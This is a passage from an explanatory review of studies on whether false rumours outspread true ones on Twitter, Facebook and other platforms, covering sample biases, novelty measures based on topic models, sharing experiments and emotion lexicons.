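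The correction uses one likelihood of attracting a link for all false rumours and another for all true ones, but individual stories differed widely. One false rumour claimed to show how to spot two-way mirrors, and 6.4% of the comments on it linked to Snopes. Another photo promised money to people who shared it, because that July had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays. People shared it 1.26 million times, but only 0.5% of the comments linked to Snopes, perhaps because it was too obviously a chain letter. The researchers wrote that they could not credibly correct for all the bias in their sample.

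Cascades of true rumours were also more likely to start from Facebook pages, which organisations and public figures run and which can have very large followings. Pages started 63% of the cascades of true rumours but only 49% of the false ones. The averages of 163 and 108 don't adjust for who uploaded the photo, so part of the lead of true rumours may reflect bigger audiences. The Snopes links may also have held back the false rumours a little. People were 4.4 times as likely to delete a reshare of a false rumour if it had drawn a Snopes link, but cascades usually continued anyway, and the researchers saw little effect on resharing in the longer run.

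In a note to the 2018 paper, Vosoughi and colleagues described the Facebook results as important but not definitive. They wrote that the sample was smaller than theirs, that it predated the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares do not necessarily mean deeper, broader or faster spread. They also pointed out that true and false rumours on Facebook differed little in depth.

The objection about sample size is weak. The Facebook study had fewer cascades, but it covered 62.5 million shares, compared with 4.5 million tweets in the Twitter data, and by Vosoughi and colleagues' own count it included about 4,000 rumours to their 2,448. The objection about the measure is much weaker now that Juul and Ugander have traced the other differences on Twitter back to size, which is what shares per upload measures. The objection about timing is more serious, because two months of data from 2013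 cannot show what happened on Facebook during the 2016 election. The sample also contains only photos.

### Posts that volunteers checked

In January 2021 Twitter began piloting Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in which volunteers attach notes to tweets and mark each tweet as misleading or not misleading. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, collected every note written up to the end of February 2022, about 20,000 from 3,257 contributors. They kept the earliest note on each tweet, which left 15,256 tweets.

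Very few people outside the pilot could see the notes, so the notes could hardly have slowed the tweets' spread. This is an advantage over the Facebook study, where friends of the person who shared a rumour could read the comments under it.

Tweets that volunteers marked as misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, and those marked as not misleading averaged 2,478. The misleading tweets came from accounts with 41% fewer followers on average, so Drolsbach and Pröllochs fitted a negative binomial regression that controlled for the author's followers, accounts followed, account age and verified status, as well as the tone and date of the tweet. The coefficient for misleading tweets was −0.456, which means they got about 37% fewer retweets than comparable tweets marked as not misleading (e^−0.456 ≈ 0.634).

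Only 872 of the 15,256 tweets (6%) were in the "not misleading" group, and they are a poor sample of accurate tweets in general. Twitter could display a note on a tweet only if the note called the tweet misleading, so volunteers had little reason to write notes defending tweets. Those who did were probably responding to tweets that were both prominent and under attack, which would get many retweets whether or not they were true. The comparison has the same selection problem as the 2018 study, but here the bias may favour accurate tweets.

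The labels are also rougher than a professional's. Only 19% of the tweets had more than one note, so most labels are the view of a single volunteer. Drolsbach and Pröllochs showed 300 of the tweets, with their notes, to seven people recruited online, who at least somewhat agreed with the label in 73% of cases. "Misleading" also covers more than "false". Volunteers could give several reasons for a note, and for 61% of the misleading tweets these included "missing important context", which can apply to a tweet with no false statements.

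Retweets also varied with the kind of misleading content. Tweets that volunteers tagged as factual errors, missing context or unverified claims got fewer retweets than those that were not misleading. Tweets with two rarer tags, manipulated media and satire, got about 59% and 51% more. But in the Facebook study, fake or falsely captioned photos averaged only 61 shares per upload, well below the average for false rumours. That study doesn't support the idea that doctored pictures explain the success of false claims in the 2018 data, for which the researchers tracked down copies of images.

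Drolsbach and Pröllochs compared the accounts that posted these tweets with those in the 2018 data. Accounts in the Birdwatch sample had about 40 times as many followers, and Twitter had verified 49% of them, compared with 2% in the 2018 data. Volunteers were checking famous people, whereas most of the rumours that the professionals had checked came from ordinary accounts. Drolsbach and Pröllochs conclude that the choice of sample plays a key role in whether misinformation appears to spread better or worse than the truth, but they do not claim that the volunteers' choice of tweets is more representative.

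*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study of Community Notes, by Renault and colleagues in 2024, also found fewer reposts, quotations and replies for posts that contributors had marked as misleading. The shortage of comparison posts has eased since the pilot. Of the roughly 970,000 English-language notes that Borenstein and colleagues downloaded in January 2025, more than a quarter (268,000) concerned posts that contributors considered not misleading, though these are still posts that somebody thought needed defending.

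Notes also became visible to the public in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December. If a visible note discourages resharing, that alone would make misleading posts spread less than others. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared tweets from before and after those dates. They found no evidence that the roll-out had reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets, apparently because the notes appeared after most of the sharing was over. Borenstein and colleagues, however, cite one analysis in which displaying a note cut the spread of a misleading post by 61% on average, and a more recent one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

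### Ten million links on seven platforms

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected all the posts they could find on seven platforms (X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn) that linked to a rated news site. This meant they didn't need a fact-checker to select stories. Most of the 10,966,502 posts date from January 2024, but the researchers used a longer period for GETTR and LinkedIn, which had few posts.

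Each post got the rating of the site it linked to, not a rating of the story itself. The ratings came from an existing list of 11,520 websites, which combines six sets of scores by fact-checkers, journalists and academics into one number from 0 to 1. Reuters and the BBC are near 1, the *New York Times* is near 0.75, Fox News is near 0.5, Breitbart is near 0.25 and Infowars is near 0. Engagement here meant likes plus reshares.

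People who link to Infowars differ from people who link to Reuters, and so do their audiences. For example, one account might have a large following and mostly share reliable sites, while another has a small following and mostly shares unreliable ones. Mosleh and colleagues therefore compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts.

| | Links to reliable sites | Engagements per link | Links to unreliable sites | Engagements per link |
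|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 90 | 100 | 10 | 107 |
| Account B | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10.7 |
| Both accounts | 100 | 91 | 100 | 20.3 |

Each account gets 7% more engagement when it links to an unreliable site. Reliable links seem to be more than four times as popular in the bottom row mostly because A has more followers than B.

A user's posts with links to the lowest-quality sites got roughly 7% more engagement than the same user's posts with links to the highest-quality ones. The direction was the same on all seven platforms. A rise of one standard deviation in site quality went with a fall of only about a hundredth of a standard deviation in engagement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Who posts a link and what it is about matter far more for engagement than the site's quality rating.

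The consistency of the gap across platforms is more striking than its size. Mosleh and colleagues found that low-quality news was much more common on platforms where most of the news came from conservative outlets, and that news did better on platforms that matched its political leaning. Yet low-quality links did better than high-quality links on left-leaning platforms too. They describe the variation in this result between platforms as not statistically significant, which is a little generous because one of their two tests gave a p-value of 0.044. However, the gap varied in size, not direction.

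The association between low-quality links and engagement was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in order of time. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend on a ranking algorithm pushing sensational links to more people. An exploratory analysis of public channels on the messaging app Telegram gave similar results. The researchers had view counts for only one of the seven platforms, X. Posts with low-quality links got more views there, but the association with views was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. Low-quality links therefore got more reactions than their extra views alone could explain.

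The gap seems to come mainly from the top of the quality scale, where five well-known outlets (the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *USA Today* and Reuters) drew comparatively little engagement per link. Mosleh and colleagues think this contributed more than any special success of low-quality sites. The association remained after they controlled for paywalls, so paywalls do not explain it. Links to these outlets may do poorly because they include so much routine coverage, in which case the 7% reflects routine news more than falsehood.

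Because the study compares each user's posts only with that user's other posts, somebody who links only to unreliable sites has almost no influence on the result, which rests on people who link to both reliable and unreliable sites. The most devoted sharers of low-quality news may get a quite different response from their followers. The sample also leaves out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, because the researchers could not obtain records of individual users' posts from them.

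#### Engagement per post and engagement in total

High-quality news got far more total engagement than low-quality news on the same platforms because people posted many more links to high-quality sites. Low-quality links got 7% more engagement each, but that wasn't enough to make up the difference. If there were ten high-quality links for every low-quality one, the high-quality links would still get more than nine times as much engagement in total.

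Total engagement shows which kind of news people on a platform mostly react to, while engagement per post shows what happens when a person chooses between two links to share or a program chooses which of two posts to put at the top of a feed. The small advantage per post would therefore affect a program that ranks posts by expected engagement, even on a platform where reliable news gets most of the likes. The size of the effect would depend on how much small differences in expected engagement change the ranking.

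Mosleh and colleagues use the distinction between per-post and total engagement to explain how some studies can find that falsehood outperforms truth while many others find that low-quality news is a small part of what people share. The Facebook study found the opposite pattern, with false rumours behind per upload but ahead in total. However, its totals cover only rumours that Snopes had written about, so they exclude the ordinary accurate news that makes up most of the total in the 2024 data.

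#### Why a site's rating does not establish the truth of a story

We cannot convert a 7% gap between sites into a gap between true and false stories without knowing what proportion of each site's stories are false. Suppose 30% of the stories people share from the worst sites are false, compared with 2% from the best sites, and a false story gets 25% more engagement than a true one. If nothing else differed, average engagement relative to a true story would be 1 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.075 for the worst sites and 1 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.005 for the best. The ratio is about 1.07, which matches the measured gap even though we assumed a 25% advantage for false stories.

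The same gap could arise even if falsehood had no effect on engagement. Low-quality sites might write angrier headlines, or cover more crime and celebrity gossip, and so get 7% more engagement for their true stories as well as their false ones. The rating also applies to the site, not to what the user wrote about the article. If someone links to an Infowars article to mock it, any engagement with that post counts as engagement with low-quality news.

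### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vosoughi and colleagues, main sample | 126,301 cascades on Twitter, up to 2016 | Claims that fact-checkers rated false or true | Cascade size | False |
| Vosoughi and colleagues, second sample | 13,240 cascades on Twitter, 2016 | Claims that three students labelled false or true | Cascade size | False |
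| Friggeri and colleagues | 16,672 photo cascades on Facebook, 2013 | Rumours that Snopes rated false or true | Shares per upload | True (163 against 108) |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 15,256 tweets, 2021–22 | Tweets that volunteers marked misleading or not | Retweets | Not misleading (misleading got 37% fewer) |
| Renault and colleagues, as reported by Borenstein and colleagues | Posts with Community Notes | Posts that contributors marked misleading or not | Reposts, quotations and replies | Not misleading |
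| Mosleh and colleagues, per post | 10,966,502 posts on seven platforms, mostly January 2024 | The same user's links to low- and high-quality sites | Likes and reshares per post | Low-quality (by about 7%) |
| Mosleh and colleagues, in total | The same posts | All links to low- and high-quality sites | Total likes and reshares | High-quality, by a wide margin |

The make-up of the "true" group is probably the most important difference between the studies. True or accurate posts did better in the Facebook and Birdwatch studies, where they were a small and unusual part of the sample, making up 9% of the cascades on Facebook and 6% of the tweets on Birdwatch. They made up 19% of the cascades in the main Twitter sample. A few posts that people defended or confirmed because everybody was talking about them can easily outperform a much larger and more varied set of false ones. The seven-platform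 study included stories whether or not anyone had doubted or vouched for them.

Differences in audience explain some of the rest. Pages with large followings started more of the true rumours on Facebook, and the researchers did not adjust for this. The Twitter studies adjusted for the size of the account's following and still reached opposite results. The accounts were mostly obscure in the 2018 data and often famous in the Birdwatch data, and a false claim may do more for an unknown account than for a celebrity whose posts are widely reshared anyway. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Drolsbach and Pröllochs' result held when they let the effect of the label vary with the characteristics of the account.

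The studies also define falsehood differently. Professional fact-checkers and the students judged claims, the volunteers judged whether a tweet would mislead, and the site ratings apply to whole sites rather than individual stories. A true but one-sided tweet by a politician could count as misleading in the Birdwatch sample, true in the 2018 sample and, if it linked to Reuters, high-quality in the 2024 sample. The advantage of false news is therefore best supported for contested rumours on Twitter. For news links in general, the evidence supports only a small advantage per post for less reliable sites, and some or all of that may be unrelated to whether the stories are true.

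## Is false news more novel, and is that why people share it?

The false rumours in the 2018 Twitter data were more novel in subject matter than the true ones to the people who retweeted them. The gap in novelty was about three times as large as the gap in cascade size. It is much less certain that people shared the false rumours because they were novel. Later experiments found that people are more willing to share a claim that would be interesting if it were true, but also that they prefer to pass on information that fits what they already believe, which tends not to surprise them.

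Vosoughi and colleagues considered novelty as an explanation after finding that the accounts that spread false news had no advantage in followers or activity. They suggested that people might share new information because it attracts attention, helps with decisions by changing how people see the world, and makes whoever shares it look well informed.

### How the researchers measured novelty

The researchers randomly selected about 5,000 users who had spread rumours, then randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users had been exposed to in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumour. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, to measure how much each rumour tweet differed from the earlier tweets.

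Given enough tweets, such a program will find that "striker", "penalty" and "league" often appear together, as do "vaccine", "dose" and "clinic". Researchers call these groups of words topics. They choose the number of topics but don't specify what the topics are. The program then describes each text as a mixture of topics, so a tweet about a footballer's vaccination might be 60% football and 40% health. Vosoughi and colleagues trained a common type of topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, on 10 million English-language tweets. They set the number of topics at 200, so the model described each tweet as a list of 200 shares that add up to 1.

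They compared these lists in three ways. Let pᵢ be the share of topic i in the rumour tweet and qᵢ its share in the earlier tweets. The Kullback–Leibler (K–L) divergence is:

K–L divergence = sum over all topics of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

It is zero when the two mixtures are identical, and it grows as the tweet gives more weight to topics that were rare in the feed. It is measured in nats, from "natural logarithm". Swapping p and q usually changes the result. The formula fails if the tweet contains a topic with a zero share in the feed, but topic models normally give every topic at least a tiny share.

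The Bhattacharyya distance is the same in both directions:

Bhattacharyya distance = −ln(sum over all topics of √(pᵢ × qᵢ))

If the mixtures are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. The less they overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger the distance.

The remaining measure, information uniqueness, comes from research on office email. Aral and Dhillon (2019), in *Unpacking Novelty*, a working paper that the Twitter study cited in an earlier version, analysed 2 million emails of 232 employees at a digital media company. They wanted to know which contacts told an employee things that nobody else did. For a contact r, where S is the number of people who emailed the employee that month:

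information uniqueness of r = sum over the other contacts q of (1 − cos(r, q)) ÷ (S − 1)

Here cos(r, q) is the cosine similarity of the two contacts' average topic mixtures. It is the sum of the products of their weights on each topic, divided by the product of the two mixtures' lengths (a mixture's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). It is 1 for identical mixtures and 0 for mixtures with no topic in common. On Twitter, earlier tweets take the place of the other contacts, so a tweet's uniqueness is its average distance from the tweets the user had been seeing.

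Suppose a model has only three topics (politics, sport and health) and a user's feed is mostly politics. The last column of the table assumes that every earlier tweet had the same mix of topics as the whole feed.

| | Politics | Sport | Health | K–L divergence (nats) | Bhattacharyya distance | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | |
| Familiar tweet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
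| Unfamiliar tweet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

For the unfamiliar tweet, politics adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) = −0.19 to the K–L divergence, sport adds nothing because its share is the same in both, and health adds 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 1.36, for a total of 1.17. Since e^1.17 is about 3.2, the topic of a typical word in the tweet is about three times as common in the tweet as in the feed. For the familiar tweet the figure is 1.03, so its topics are about as common as the user would expect. The Bhattacharyya sum for the unfamiliar tweet is √0.07 + √0.04 + √0.07 = 0.73, which gives a Bhattacharyya distance of −ln(0.73), or about 0.32.

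The measures can disagree. If half the tweets in a feed are purely about politics and half purely about sport, a tweet about a politician at a football match might be half of each. It has the same mix of topics as the feed as a whole, so its K–L divergence and Bhattacharyya distance are both 0. But its mix differs from that of every single tweet the user has seen, so its average uniqueness is 0.29.

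In the Twitter data, false rumours scored higher than true ones on all three novelty measures. The K–S statistics were 0.457 for information uniqueness, 0.433 for K–L divergence and 0.415 for Bhattacharyya distance. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The fact that all three measures agree adds little evidence, though, because they are all calculated from the same topic mixtures.

The sample of each user's feed was also small. Dividing 25,000 tweets among 5,000 users gives five each, while somebody who follows a few hundred accounts could easily receive thousands in two months. Five tweets miss most of the subjects a person has been reading about, which makes the scores noisy. The noise should affect true and false rumours alike, so it is unlikely to have produced the gap. The 60-day limit also means that a rumour a user saw a year earlier counts as new, and old hoaxes do recirculate.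 Aral and Dhillon dealt with the same difficulty by trying two extremes, one assuming that employees remembered everything since the start of the study and the other that they remembered only the previous month.

### Unusual subjects and surprising claims

A topic model of this type ignores word order and uses only which words appear. "The Pope has endorsed the candidate" and "The Pope has refused to endorse the candidate" would get almost the same topic mixture, and so almost the same novelty score, although only the first would astonish most readers. Conversely, the result of a curling match is novel to somebody whose feed is all politics, but it probably won't surprise them.

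To protect employees' privacy, Aral and Dhillon replaced every word in the employees' emails with a code before analysing them. The topic model still worked, because the codes occurred together in the same patterns as the words had. Since the model uses these patterns and not the words' meanings, it cannot detect that a claim contradicts what a reader believes.

Aral and Dhillon complained that researchers used "novelty" too loosely. They asked which message is more novel, one with two new pieces of information closely related to what you know, or one with a single piece unlike anything you have seen. They distinguished the diversity of a set of messages (how many subjects it covers), the total amount of non-repeated information in it, and its uniqueness (how far it lies from everything else). The published version, *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, keeps this division. All three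 Twitter measures measure distance, so they favour the message unlike anything you have seen. Suppose a mayor who has been in the news for weeks resigns today. The resignation may be the most important new fact in the feed, yet it would score low because the feed is already full of news about the mayor.

A topic measure also picks up whatever the poster adds to the claim. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024), a study of news during a health crisis, compared the topic diversity of false and true news, both in the underlying claims and in the posts about them. The difference was larger in the posts, because diversity rose more from claim to post for false news. False claims that contained conspiracy theories were no more diverse than other false claims, but posts about them were, by 0.136 standard deviations. These results concern diversity rather than how much a post differs from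 a reader's feed. But some of the novelty of a false rumour on Twitter may likewise come from the joke, complaint or hashtag around it.

Newer methods compare texts by meaning, using lists of numbers like those that Vosoughi and colleagues used to match tweets with fact-checks. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025), which examines President Trump's posts on Truth Social, turns each post into a list of 384 numbers. It then measures each day's novelty as the energy distance between that day's posts and those in a seven-day reference window. The energy distance is based on how far apart the posts in the two sets are, allowing for how spread out each set is. This measure can pick up a change of wording or emphasis within one subject, which a topic mixture may miss. But it compares Trump's posts with his other posts, not with what his readers have seen, and a text can be far from earlier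 texts without being surprising.

### Did novelty make people share?

Vosoughi and colleagues said that novel information is more likely to be retweeted, but wrote that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets" or that it is the only reason why people retweet false news more. The article itself gives statistics for how novel the true and false rumours were, but not for how much novelty raises the chance of a retweet.

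All 5,000 users in the sample had spread a rumour, which makes it hard to estimate the chance that someone who sees a rumour will retweet it. If 2% of the people who see each rumour retweet it, whatever they have been reading, the retweeters will have the same novelty scores on average as everyone else who saw it. But if false rumours tend to be about unusual subjects, their retweeters will still have higher scores than the retweeters of true rumours, even though novelty influenced nobody's decision to share. Detecting an influence would require the novelty scores of people who saw the same rumour and did not retweet it.

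Wide sharing could also have produced the higher novelty scores. A rumour about a fishing quota starts among people whose feeds are full of fishing. If it spreads further, it reaches people who have seen almost nothing on the subject, and for them it scores as highly novel. False cascades were larger than true ones, so more of their users were probably new to the subject. Juul and Ugander matched cascades by size when they compared depth and breadth, but they did not do this for novelty. Doing so would help to separate the two explanations.

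False news may also be more novel because it is made up. Several reporters usually cover a real event, and people discuss it for days, so a user's feed may already contain the story by the time they retweet something about it. A made-up event has no independent witnesses and little earlier coverage, so it would look novel whether or not readers care about novelty.

*The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) argues that if readers engage with false stories because the stories are novel, readers should also engage with them on mainstream sites, not only on sites that specialise in fake news. The paper's data do not show this, and it offers a different model, in which outlets adapt to their readers. This objection counts against the idea that falsehood is attractive wherever it appears, but less against the idea that invented stories are attractive. A false story in a mainstream paper is more often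 an honest mistake, and a misreported budget figure is no more novel than the correct one.

Another possibility is that people share news as they share gossip. Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, argue that data on how stories spread cannot show why people share them. They say that believing a story does not explain why someone would share it more eagerly, so something else about false news must have motivated people, perhaps that it was more unusual or striking. But in their account, people share mainly to take part in their own social circle. On this view, gossip must be new to the people who receive it and must also concern something they care about. That would limit the appeal of stories about subjects wholly new to them, which a topic model scores as most novel.

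### Why an invented story can be more novel

Fake news made to generate engagement "is not constrained by reality" and can therefore play on people's natural biases, Yesilaltay (2020) said in *Spring 2020 Webinar Emerging research in collective intelligence*, a talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris.

A small calculation shows how the freedom to invent stories might help. Suppose every possible story has a score for how striking it is, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A local reporter who picks the most striking of 10 real events will get a score of about 1.5 on average. Someone who invents 1,000 stories and keeps the most striking will get about 3.2. The extra choice brings diminishing returns, since 100 stories would already give about 2.5.

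This advantage is smaller for a large news organisation, which chooses from everything that happened in the world that day. Real events can also be stranger than anything a hoaxer would try. The calculation assumes that inventors look for something new, but many reuse what has worked before, such as a false report of a celebrity's death or a photograph that supposedly brings luck to anyone who shares it.

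The argument also doesn't cover false news that nobody made up to be striking, such as honest mistakes, misdated old photographs and garbled statistics. These may still become more striking as they spread, because people are more likely to pass on a misreading that improves a story than one that spoils it, but this process is weaker and slower than deliberate invention.

The measured gap in novelty between true and false rumours in the 2018 data was very large. This is surprising because fact-checkers mostly look into true claims that sound false, which should have made the true rumours nearly as odd as the false ones. Either the false rumours were still much stranger, or the topic model was measuring something other than strangeness, such as a lack of earlier coverage.

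### Experiments on interest and surprise

In the talk, Yesilaltay also proposed that some people share news they suspect is inaccurate because they care about its "interestingness-if-true" (how interesting it would be if it were true) as well as its accuracy. In three preregistered experiments, 904 participants read true and false news and rated each item for accuracy, for how interesting it would be if true, and for how likely they were to share it. They were more willing to share items they rated as more accurate, and items they rated as more interesting if true. They rated the false news as less accurate than the true news, but more interesting if true.

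Overall, the participants were more likely to share the true news. The false news had the advantage that the argument from invention predicts, but its lower perceived accuracy outweighed that advantage. The experiments measured what people said they would share, and the same people rated how interesting the stories were. Someone who already wants to share a story may call it interesting to justify sharing it. A claim can also be interesting without being novel, for example because it would have serious consequences for the reader.

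Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024), in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, tested novelty more directly. They define novelty as the degree to which information is not yet in a person's memory, and surprise as the response to information that conflicts with the person's expectations. New evidence for something a person already believes is therefore novel but unsurprising.

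They began with 223 tweets from politically neutral news organisations such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Twitter did not reveal which tweets a person had seen, so they used time as a proxy for novelty, assuming that earlier tweets about an event are more novel than later ones. Later tweets got far fewer retweets. Taken literally, the coefficient of −3.44 means that a tweet posted one standard deviation later got about 97% fewer. An effect this large suggests that time reflects more than novelty. Twitter also promoted recent posts, and people lose interest in old events even if they know little about them.

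Goebel and colleagues then looked at who had retweeted some of these tweets. They estimated each person's politics on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on which members of Congress the person followed. The average was 0.29 for people who retweeted liberal-leaning tweets and 0.36 for those who retweeted conservative-leaning ones. In a second set of tweets, the averages were 0.26 and 0.38. People tended to share tweets that agreed with their views, which are probably not the tweets that surprised them most.

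The researchers ran two experiments to control what people believed and what they had already seen. In one, 226 students played an editor's assistant at a news organisation and read an interview with a fire chief. The chief told half of them that people who take risks make better firefighters, and the other half that they make worse ones. The students then received two more pieces of evidence, which either supported or contradicted the chief and were either repeated from the interview or new. They rated how novel and surprising the evidence was, and decided whether to send none, one or both of the pieces to the editor. In the other experiment, 301 paid online workers did a similar task about whether an unnamed country should join the European Union.

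| | Firefighters (226 students) | European Union (301 online workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that fits the person's belief: odds ratio for passing on more of it | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Evidence the person had not seen before: odds ratio for passing on more of it | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between ratings of novelty and of surprise | −0.24 | −0.18 |

Neither odds ratio for novelty differed significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. New evidence did not surprise people more than repeated evidence did. Evidence that fitted their beliefs surprised them less, and they passed on more of it. These results contradict the simple idea that people share novel information because it surprises them.

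These experiments do not show that novelty has no effect on sharing. The participants did not rate the new evidence as more novel than the repeated evidence, so they apparently didn't notice the difference. The experiments therefore didn't test what people do when something strikes them as new. Both kinds of evidence were also about the same subject, so a topic model would have given them nearly the same mixture of topics, and the 2018 measures would hardly have registered the difference between them.

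The task was also unlike sharing on social media. Participants had to send the editor whatever was needed to understand the conclusion that the total evidence supported, which gave them a good reason to choose evidence for that conclusion. They had no followers to impress, and nothing depended on their choice. All the evidence was fictional, so the experiments did not compare true claims with false ones.

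Goebel and colleagues also cite studies in which novelty did help content spread. People passed on antismoking messages more when the arguments were novel, and novel information about COVID-19 spread faster than familiar information. But in other research they mention, people passed on novel content more by email and familiar content more on social media. The effect of novelty seems to depend on the setting. No experiment described here has varied how unfamiliar a subject is to a reader and then counted real reshares.

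### When novelty makes a claim harder to believe

Repetition makes claims easier to believe (the illusory truth effect), and Goebel and colleagues note that familiarity can also encourage people to share false news. Novel claims lack this advantage, and readers are likely to doubt those that conflict with what they already think.

A more surprising claim can therefore attract more interest but also more doubt, which have opposite effects on sharing. In the invented example below, people share a claim only if they believe it.

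| Claim | Readers who believe it | Believers who share it | All readers who share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved its budget | 95% | 1% | about 1% |
| A man survived a fall from the 40th floor | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A man fell from the 40th floor and walked home unhurt | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The claim in the middle does best, and the most surprising claim does no better than the dullest. Contested rumours of the kind people send to Snopes are often in the middle. This trade-off between interest and belief would also explain how false news could do worse than true news in the experiments but better on Twitter. If readers can see that a story is dubious, it loses more through disbelief than it gains through interest. If they cannot tell, or if the true stories around it sound just as dubious, a false story keeps its advantage in interest and loses little by being false. Some people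 do share what they doubt, which would raise the figure in the last row.

Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that sharing unusual information makes a person look well informed. But Yesilaltay described evidence that sharing fake news damages a person's reputation in a way that is hard to repair, and that this partly explains why most people are reluctant to do it. The same startling story can have either effect, depending on whether the sharer's friends believe it and whether somebody later shows that it was false.

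Doubt may also matter more when people decide whether to share a story than it does later. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports research on headlines that begin with a word such as "Shocking". Readers tended to doubt these headlines at first, but the doubt faded and they came to believe the claims. A headline can begin this way even if the story is ordinary. Some readers may therefore decide not to reshare such a headline on the day it appears, but believe it a few weeks later.

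## Which emotions go with the spread of false news?

A topic model can show that a rumour has an unusual subject, but not that it surprised anybody. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore also analysed the replies, and found more words expressing surprise and disgust in replies to false rumours than in replies to true ones. In the same data, though, the false rumours that drew surprise and disgust spread less widely than other false rumours. Researchers who scored the emotion in the posts instead of the replies have mostly found that angrier posts are shared more widely.

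### How a word list turns text into emotions

An emotion lexicon is a list of words, each tagged with one or more emotions. Vosoughi and colleagues used one from the National Research Council of Canada. It covers 141,820 English words and eight emotions (anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust), and a companion list covers 32,389 Twitter hashtags. The eight emotions come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged them on a wheel so that each has an opposite.

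The researchers removed web addresses, usernames and very common words from each reply, corrected the spelling, and looked up every remaining word. They then calculated the share of matched words that went with each emotion. If the replies to a tweet contain ten matched words, five for surprise, three for fear and two for sadness, the tweet scores 50% surprise, 30% fear and 20% sadness.

Because the scores are shares, they don't measure how emotional a text is. A calm reply whose only emotional word is mildly sad scores 100% sadness, while a furious paragraph with a few sad words might score 80% anger. Pröllochs and colleagues, who scored the replies to the same rumours with the same lexicon, list this among the limits of their method.

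Looking up single words also misses negation and sarcasm. "I don't trust this" counts towards trust. The usual lists of very common words to remove include "not", so cleaning the text may delete the negation before the lookup. "Wonderful reporting, well done" counts as praise even when somebody writes it under an obvious hoax.

The lexicon's emotion scores also reflect the subject of a text, not just the feeling in it. In examples from Pröllochs and colleagues, a tweet about unconfirmed reports that a coalition air strike had wounded the leader of Islamic State counts towards anger because it contains "strike". "Earthquake" counts towards surprise, "police" towards trust, and "food" towards joy, even in a tweet about the Food Network. Two sets of rumours could therefore differ in emotion scores just because one has more stories about disasters or the police.

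Pröllochs and colleagues tested the lexicon by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the sentiment and emotions in a set of rumours. The rank correlations, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.11 for sentiment and 0.13 for emotions. The researchers take this as support for the method because both values are positive and statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.13 means that the lexicon's ranking accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's ranking (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Random errors mostly blur real differences, and a very large dataset can make up for that, but not for errors that depend on a rumour's subject, because these would affect true and false rumours differently.

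### What people wrote in reply

Only tweets with replies can have a score, and only 18,645 of the false cascades (23%) and 3,499 of the true ones (14%) had replies. The second column of the table shows whether an emotion made up a larger share of the replies to false or to true rumours, and the third gives the K–S statistic from the 2018 article. The last column comes from Pröllochs and colleagues, who related the emotions in the replies to the size of the cascades.

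| Emotion in the replies | Commoner for | K–S statistic | False cascades with more of it were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False rumours | 0.205 | Smaller |
| Disgust | False rumours | 0.102 | Smaller |
| Fear | False rumours | | Smaller |
| Joy | True rumours | 0.061 | Not significantly different |
| Trust | True rumours | 0.060 | Larger |
| Anticipation | True rumours | 0.038 | Larger |
| Sadness | True rumours | 0.037 | Not significantly different |
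| Anger | True rumours | | Larger |

Vosoughi and colleagues say in their abstract that false stories inspired fear, but they give no statistic for it when they discuss the replies. The rows for fear and anger take their comparison of false and true rumours from Pröllochs and colleagues. Surprise is the only emotion with a large gap, and even that is less than half the gap in topic novelty (0.457). In the 2018 article, the four emotions associated with true stories have gaps of only 4 to 6 percentage points where the curves are furthest apart.

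Vosoughi and colleagues read the surprise in replies as support for their idea that false news spreads because it is new to people. But a reply can express surprise at the story ("Wow, I had no idea") or at the people who believe it ("Wow, I can't believe people fall for this"). Both would count towards surprise, though only the first writer is likely to pass the story on. The second kind of reply may be fairly common in this sample, because the researchers found the rumours through replies that linked to a fact-check.

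The researchers checked for disagreement using a different word list. Replies to false rumours contained 13% more words of dissent than replies to true ones, while words of assent did not differ significantly. Words of both kinds made up only 0.5% to 2.8% of the text, so Vosoughi and colleagues drew no conclusion from this. Still, the difference in dissent fits the possibility that some of the surprise and disgust came from people who did not believe the story.

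Another difficulty is that a reply comes after the post, often while other people are already resharing it, so it cannot have caused earlier reshares. The people who reply also may not be the people who reshare. If 1,000 people retweet a rumour and 20 reply to it, the emotion score is based only on the 20 who replied.

### Common in false news, but not in the false news that spreads

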